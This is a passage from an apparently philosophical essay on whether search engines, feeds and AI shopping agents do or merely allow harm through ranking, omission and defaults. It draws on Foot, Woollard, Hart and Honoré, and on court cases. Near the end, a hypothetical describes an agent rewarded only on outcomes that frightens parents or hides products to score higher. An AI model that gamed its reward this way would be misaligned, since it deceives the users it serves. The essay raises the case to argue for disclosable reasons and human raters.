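| Defamation | Whose statement it is, and what a distributor knew | True but one-sided selection |
| Unfair commercial practices | The likely effect on a consumer's decision | Who wrote the content |
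| Proximate cause | Whether the harm was foreseeable despite other people's acts | Who profited |

A person's ability to resist being steered matters directly only in consumer law, chiefly in the American test for unfair practices. That is strange, because most people would blame a service more for steering a ten-year-old than for steering a travel agent.

### Ordering, omitting and removing a barrier

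An omission can cause harm rather than merely allow it. *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (Foot, 1967) gives the example of an actor who spoils a performance by failing to turn up. The actor had taken on the part, and the rest of the cast were relying on that. An assistant is in a similar position if a parent asks "Which heater is safe for a child's bedroom?" and its answer leaves out the fire warning. A video app that never happens to show that parent a film about fire safety is more like a passer-by who fails to turn off a stranger's leaking tap.

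Removing a barrier to harm can also count as either doing or allowing harm. *If This Is My Body* (Woollard, 2013) describes Bob, who has a snake bite and must reach a hospital, and Victor, who is trapped in the path of a rolling boulder. A parked car would stop the boulder, but Bob drives it away and Victor dies. If the car is Bob's, he has only withdrawn his own help, so he allows the death. If it is Victor's, Bob has taken away Victor's protection, so he does harm.

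On this account, a search engine that stops listing a fire-safety page usually withdraws its own help. An email service that sorts a parent's recall alerts into a folder the parent never opens removes protection the parent had arranged. A feed that drops posts from a safety group the parent chose to follow is closer to the email service, even though the company owns the feed.

Woollard also distinguishes facts that are part of the sequence leading to a harm from background conditions. The fact that the app showed the parent heater C can be part of that sequence, whereas the fact that it did not show heater A is normally a background condition. This distinction gives some moral support to judges who treat promoting a post differently from hosting it.

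The support is limited, because on a page with fixed places, promoting C and demoting A are the same operation. The answer depends on who is complaining. The parent who bought C can point to something the app did, while the maker of A has lost only a place on somebody else's page. Woollard adds that we don't usually say a person has done or allowed a harm that came about entirely through someone else's independent choice.

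Warren Quinn's account implies more responsibility for companies that leave a system running. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his example of a passenger who could stop a train before it hits someone tied to the track, but lets it continue in order to reach a destination. Quinn thinks the passenger kills that person, because the train is acting as the passenger's agent. It would not be a killing if the passenger had another reason for not stopping the train and would not have minded someone else stopping it.

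A platform resembles Quinn's passenger if it leaves a feed unchanged because the feed brings in revenue, but not if it leaves a harmful post up because its moderators have a backlog, and would be glad if somebody else removed it. The same company can be in both positions, wanting the feed to continue but happy to lose one dangerous video. A company that learns of the danger only after launch is also hard to classify. Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh (2025), in *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, report Hanna's argument that attempts to separate letting one's own earlier act do harm from merely allowing harm tend to turn it into doing harm, and vice versa.

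Quinn thought that the distinction between doing and allowing harm affects how strong a justification a person needs. He thought blame depends much more on motive and expected harm, so doing harm is not always more blameworthy than allowing it. So whether a system does or allows harm matters most when deciding how it should act, and less when deciding afterwards how severely to blame its makers.

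Lack of a harmful aim is a poor excuse in either case. Foot counts merchants who knowingly sold poisoned cooking oil as murderers, though nobody's death was part of their plan. The shop owner who ranks heaters without a cut-out switch first, for the commission, does a milder version of the same wrong.

### When somebody else decides

All eight services affect the world largely through other people's decisions. In *Causation in the Law*, the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the classic argument that this can relieve the earlier party of responsibility. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), a criminal law article, quotes their principle that a "free, deliberate, and informed" intervention by a second person, who means to exploit the situation, normally relieves the first of responsibility. The House of Lords drew on this principle in *Kennedy (No 2)*, where a drug user had died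 after choosing to inject himself.

According to the article, the formula does not fit many decisions. In *Field*, a man spent months secretly drugging his victim and making him doubt his sanity, then encouraged him to drink whisky until he died. The victim knew he was drinking whisky, and nobody forced him. The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction on the ground that his decision was uninformed, because he did not know about the plan to kill him, but this strains the meaning of "uninformed".

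The philosopher Joel Feinberg offered a better explanation. He argued that the more predictable a second person's reaction is, the less it tends to break the causal connection between the first person's act and the outcome, whether or not the reaction is voluntary. The strength of the stimulus also matters. If a slight stimulus sets off an extraordinary act, the second person's character explains most of it. But someone who deliberately exploits a known weakness cannot escape responsibility by pointing out that a slight stimulus was enough.

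Ranking works through predictable reactions. Trivago could not know which users would click on the green offer, but it could be confident that most clicks would go there. Trivago produced this pattern even though each click was voluntary. The Buffalo shooting is different because hardly any heavy users of social media commit murder. Feinberg's view therefore supports the New York majority without requiring it to treat every user's choice as breaking the chain of causation. In Nylah Anderson's case, the two approaches lead to the same conclusion, since a ten-year-old who copies a video is not well informed and her behavior is foreseeable.

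Services also point to what users failed to do, such as scrolling down or opening a link. *Omissions, Non-Interventions and Causation* (2025) discusses the view that one agent's failure to prevent an outcome cannot relieve another of causal responsibility for it. On that view, a reader's failure to check an AI Overview does not reduce Google's contribution to the outcome. This seems right, and it fits the Munich court's refusal to accept the links as an excuse for Google.

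A platform may say instead that the child would have seen the video on another app anyway. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* answers this defence with the example of an assassin, Sassan, who shoots Victor while a second assassin stands ready to shoot him if Sassan hesitates. Sassan has killed Victor even though Victor would have died anyway. Other apps may reduce how much good a platform would do by changing its recommendations, but the platform has still recommended the video, not merely allowed another app to recommend it.

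### Contributing to another person's wrong

Where somebody else is clearly the main wrongdoer, such as a scammer who buys an advertisement, the service may be complicit. Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, treat complicity as a matter of degree. At minimum, they require that a person knew, or could and should have known, both that the act could contribute to someone else's and that the other person's act was wrong. Sharing the wrongdoer's purpose makes things worse, but complicity does not require it.

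*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* summarizes their account, in which the blame an accomplice deserves depends on the badness of the wrong, the accomplice's responsibility, the size of the contribution and the degree of shared purpose. The contribution counts for more when it is close to the harm in the causal chain, and whether it could be reversed also matters.

Suppose a fraudulent advertisement for a heater reaches 500 people through search and 50,000 through recommendations. A service that both hosts and recommends it contributes far more to the fraud than one that only hosts it. If the service learns of the fraud on Monday and could stop recommending the advertisement that afternoon, each day it waits adds to its responsibility. *Taamneh* rightly requires more than this before a service is liable for aiding a terrorist attack, because finding a company complicit in murder is far more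 serious than requiring it to stop promoting a video.

Lepora and Goodin also hold that contributing to a wrong can be the right thing to do if it is the only way to achieve a greater good, even though the contribution is still wrong in itself. For example, a platform might keep an extremist's video up because investigators and journalists need it, but stop recommending it to everyone else.

Complicity explains much less about hotel lists or autoplay. A hotel that accepts a high place on Expedia has wronged nobody, so Expedia cannot be its accomplice. Any fault in those cases must lie in how the service treats its own users.

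### No neutral order, but different aims

Services can reply that they have to put something first. Thaler and Sunstein (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism*, make the general argument with a company cafeteria where the order of the food affects what people eat. The director could arrange the food to benefit the customers, at random, or to make them as fat as possible. Thaler and Sunstein think hardly anyone would defend the last two, and that the director might as well help the customers.

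They make the same argument about defaults. In one study they cite, initial enrolment in a company savings plan rose from 49 to 86 percent when employees were enrolled unless they opted out, rather than only if they opted in. Either rule affects what employees do, and "no savings" is not a naturally neutral starting point. Requiring everyone to choose is also a decision by the employer, and some employees would prefer not to choose.

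The list of options for the cafeteria leaves out putting the most profitable food first, which is the option that matters most in these cases. The director has to choose some order, but that doesn't justify choosing this one, even though the director would not be trying to harm anyone and many customers might like the food.

Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, quoted in Collins's *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* (2018), develop this reply. They accept that shaping people's choices must be permissible where it is unavoidable. But they distinguish choices that someone shapes on purpose from choices equally distorted by accident, because calculated shaping "imposes the will of one agent on another". Expedia's shuffled lists affected clicks without pushing anybody toward a particular hotel. American's screen science may have had an effect of similar size, but it was meant to sell American's seats.

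This reply is strong against the airlines but more awkward for well-meaning designers, because an assistant that puts the safest heater first to protect a child also shapes a choice on purpose. Hausman and Welch would distinguish giving the parent facts and arguments from exploiting the parent's inattention. The assistant can give facts and arguments by putting the heater first and saying why.

Whether deliberate ordering amounts to manipulation depends on the definition. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) reports that Robert Noggle divides existing accounts of manipulation into three groups: influence that bypasses reason, pressure short of coercion, and trickery. Amazon's cancellation screens fit the pressure account, because customers knew they wanted to cancel and had to work to do it. Trivago's green type fits trickery. A feed that slowly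 makes someone fond of outrage looks most like influence that bypasses reason.

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentional, hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions. They think even the healthy cafeteria is plausibly manipulative, though it may be justified. A list of hotels is a doubtful case under their definition. Everyone can see that the hotels are in some order, and if Ursu is right, people click near the top mainly because looking further takes effort. Stopping early can be sensible, in which case the list exploits no weakness in reasoning. A platform that sells the top place without saying so commits a different wrong by misusing its users' reasonable trust that the order is meant to help them.

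People can also notice an influence and still be swayed by it. The e-book readers who saw a "sponsored" label still mostly followed the chatbot's advice. Under Susser and colleagues' definition, manipulation is hidden, so an honest label removes most of the case for calling the influence manipulation, but the influence may still be unfair. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to them, argues that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so researchers have to test whether people lose control of their choices rather than infer it from the definition.

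### Three accounts of the legal line

One argument that the law roughly tracks moral responsibility starts from control. It makes no sense to blame a telephone company for an insult it could neither hear nor prevent. But a business that picks ten posts out of 500 chooses the criteria and could have picked ten others. The more power it has over what people see, the better it can avoid harm, so it should answer for more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Samuel Scheffler argues that people who hold themselves to moral requirements must already attach special importance to what they do, as opposed to what they merely allow.

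There is some evidence that courts draw on ordinary moral thinking here. *Causation Outside the Law* summarises Hart and Honoré's claim that the distinction between a cause and a mere condition is often a matter of fact, not legal policy, and that people already draw it in everyday life. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, finds support in experimental psychology for Hart and Honoré's two main principles, which concern whether an event was abnormal and whether it was somebody's choice.

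This argument is weak because the tests measure control over different things. A host that has received proof that a post is false fully controls whether the post stays up, whatever role it played in ordering the page. Coyote controls when a report disappears but does not know whether a given report is true. If control over the outcome is what matters morally, American law ignores much of the control that hosts have, and European law counts some control that has little to do with fault.

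On a rival account, the legal line exists to protect speech. Suppose a platform receives complaints about 1,000 posts, and 100 of the complaints are justified. Checking each one costs $30, while a typical post earns the platform a few cents. If the platform is liable for every unlawful post it knows about, its cheapest option is to delete all 1,000, including the 900 lawful ones. Immunity prevents this, but it does not mean that the platform behaved well, just as a time limit on lawsuits does not mean that old wrongs were acceptable.

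Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Apply Equally To Algorithmic Recommendations* (2026) extends this argument to ranking. According to the article, a recommendation is an opinion protected by the First Amendment, so suits over recommendations would fail even without the immunity. Removing it would make those suits more expensive to defeat, which would hurt small services most. The article adds that in the 2000s, people overwhelmed by their news feeds were desperate for software to sort them.

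This explains Section 230 convincingly. It also implies that winning on immunity is almost no evidence of whether a platform deserves blame, which platforms rarely stress. But it explains the other tests poorly, because the New York judges who asked whether a massacre was foreseeable, and the agency rules that forbid secret commissions, were not mainly protecting lawful posts. The arithmetic above also matters much less for recommendations, because a platform can stop recommending posts without deleting anything.

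On the most radical account, there is no line. If Trivago enlarged the green offer on its page one point of type at a time and shrank the others until only the green one was legible, no single step would turn the list into a decision made for the user. Knowledge, self-interest, contribution and ease of resistance also come in degrees, and Feinberg's test of expectability is explicitly a matter of degree. On this view, "conduit" and "publisher" only name the two ends of a scale, and courts waste their time arguing over which name fits a feed.

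This is right about the strength of influence. But a boundary can be vague and still separate clear cases, as the one between a child and an adult does, and the law often has to fix a precise point on a scale because people need to know what to do. Some of the relevant differences are also not gradual, such as whether the provider took a secret payment, or whether the software invented an accusation or repeated one that a source had made. Rules that depend on facts like these are easier to defend than rules that depend on how active a service is.

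### Passive but blameworthy, active but blameless

Suppose a message board in the United States carries a post that falsely accuses a childminder of hurting children. The childminder sends the board a court ruling that clears her. The owner reads it, believes it and leaves the post up because it attracts visitors. The board never ranked or recommended the post, and under *Zeran* it is immune. By Lepora and Goodin's standard, it is plainly complicit. In the EU, it would lose the hosting exemption because its owner knew the post was false. In this respect, European law is closer to ordinary moral judgment.

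Treating all content alike, which counted in the companies' favour in *Taamneh*, can also hide fault. Foot's merchants presumably sold to all customers alike too. The comparison is unfair to a platform that knows a few of its billions of videos are dangerous but cannot tell which. It becomes fairer if the platform has a list of those videos, or could easily make one and chooses not to.

An example of the opposite mismatch is a charity that runs a forum for people in distress. Its software moves posts with helpline numbers to the top and hides posts that describe methods of suicide. To improve its service, the charity determines what users see and in what order, so it has control under a broad reading of *Coyote*. Few people would blame the charity for this, and many would blame it if it listed the newest posts first instead. The majority's reasoning in *Anderson* can also apply to a blameless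 platform, since it does not depend on what the platform knew.

These two errors have different consequences. A service that wrongly loses an immunity or exemption can still defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care, although the defence costs money. If a service wrongly keeps its immunity, the case ends without a court examining its conduct. This is a stronger reason to prefer narrow immunities for large companies, which can afford to defend themselves, than for volunteers who run message boards.

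### Who is to blame for heater C?

Suppose a shopping agent buys heater C for a child's bedroom. C has no cut-out switch, and it overheats and burns the child. Four parties contributed to the purchase. The developer trained a language model that favours products in the first column. The deployer, a shopping company, built the agent on that model and gave extra weight to products whose sellers pay it commission. The seller paid the commission and wrote a misleading sentence about safety. The parent asked for "a safe heater" and pressed "confirm".

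Suppose that without the column bias, the commission weight and the misleading sentence, 5 of every 100 such requests would end with C, and that each of the three doubles that number. Together they raise it to 40. Removing any one of them would lower it to 20, so each accounts for half of the 40 purchases. These shares add up to more than 100 percent because the causes multiply one another's effects. Although compensation has to add up to the victim's loss, shares of blame do not have to add up to 100 percent. A company cannot reduce its own fault just by finding another company that was also at fault.

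How much blame each party deserves depends mainly on what it knew and what it wanted. The seller knew that C had no cut-out switch and misled buyers about its safety to make money, which puts it closest to Foot's merchants. The deployer chose the commission weight, asked parents to trust its agent and could have tested what the agent bought. The developer deserves little blame if it measured the column bias, told the deployer about it and explained how to correct for it by shuffling the products. It deserves much more if it knew of the bias and advertised the model as an impartial shopper.

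The parent probably deserves very little blame. People use such an agent so that they don't have to compare eight heaters themselves, and they can be expected to press "confirm" on a product described as safe. The parent would deserve more blame if the agent had said that heater C had no cut-out switch and the parent had bought it anyway because it was cheap.

Some philosophers think that learning systems create a "responsibility gap". Blaming someone for a harm seems to require that the person controlled what happened and could have foreseen it. A learning system can behave in ways that its developers neither chose nor predicted, and the system itself cannot deserve blame. If both points hold, there may be no one to hold responsible for a harm, even though it came from something that looks like a decision.

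The argument proves less than it seems to, because foreseeing a kind of harm is usually enough for moral responsibility. A company can know that models often favour some position, and that a test would show which, without predicting that its model will favour the second column. Lepora and Goodin's standard of "could and should have known" covers a company that did not run the test. Otherwise, a company could create a responsibility gap by cancelling its tests.

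A gap in moral responsibility can remain. Suppose the developer tests a model thoroughly and the deployer monitors its purchases, but a combination of listings that nobody has seen before still leads it to buy C. Perhaps nobody is to blame for the first such purchase. Nobody may be to blame when a well-maintained brake fails either, and the law may still make the company pay. But the gap closes quickly, because whoever learns of the first fire and leaves the agent unchanged is responsible for the second.

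Many small contributions are a more serious problem in practice. If 200 engineers each make a change that slightly raises the number of bad purchases, each can truthfully say that their own change hardly mattered. The company can avoid this by making one person responsible for measuring the combined effect before release. If it appoints no one, whoever made that decision can be held responsible for it.

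### What a system should count as its own act

People assign blame after harm has occurred, but a designer has to decide beforehand whether a system should treat its ordering, omissions and defaults as its own actions.

A system should be held morally responsible for how it orders a list, because it can't show a list without producing some order, even a random one. The reason for putting a heater first therefore needs to be one that serves the user.

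Defaults are similar, but it is harder to tell whether a default is good. Thaler and Sunstein suggest setting the default to what most people would pick if they had to choose, requiring people to choose, or using the default that the fewest people opt out of. The last method is risky when a system is persuasive or convenient. If nearly all parents keep whichever heater the agent puts in the basket, a low opt-out rate shows only that people rarely change the basket. Suppose 100 parents see the same facts about an oil-filled heater and a fan heater and have to choose. If 70 take the oil-filled one, that is much better evidence for making it the default. Even this test fails if earlier recommendations have changed what the parents want.

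Omissions need a narrower rule, because any answer leaves out almost everything. Foot's actor and Woollard's car suggest that the system should count an omission as its own act when it has taken on the job of informing the user about that matter, or when it takes away something the user had arranged to see. An assistant that recommends a heater for a child's room has taken on the job of mentioning the fire risk, but not of mentioning that the parent could save money by changing electricity supplier.

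Treating an effect as the system's own act does not mean that the system should bring about the best effect by any means. If a developer rewards an agent only for how many children end up with safe heaters, frightening parents with pictures of burnt nurseries, or hiding a safe but confusing product, could score higher than an honest comparison. Under such a reward, doing harm and allowing it count the same, as they do for consequentialists, and deceiving the user carries no separate weight. Foot's example of a judge who could prevent a deadly riot by framing an innocent man shows why many people reject this reasoning. The judge would be injuring one person to help others, and the duty not to injure is normally stronger than the duty to help.

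A better rule restricts the means by requiring the system to order and describe products only for reasons it could disclose without spoiling the effect on the user's choice. This rule allows "This one is first because it switches itself off when it tips over," but not "This one is first because you rarely look further" or "I asked about noise because the other heater is quieter and I didn't want you to think about fire."

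The rule affects how developers should train and evaluate such systems. Raters could see the user's request and every passage the system retrieved, and rate the answer before any user reacts to it. They could then notice a missing warning, which a user's thumbs-up would not reveal because users don't know what the system left out. Developers could also vary the order that users see. If the order has a large effect on what people buy, developers should require better reasons for it and should not reward the system for that influence.

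Raters are slower and more expensive than clicks, they will sometimes disagree about which omissions matter, and they may impose their own caution on a parent who knowingly prefers a cheaper heater. The system can reduce that last problem by asking the parent, or by showing the cheaper heater with a plain statement of the risk. But claiming that the system has no influence would not avoid the problem, because it still has to put one of the heaters first.
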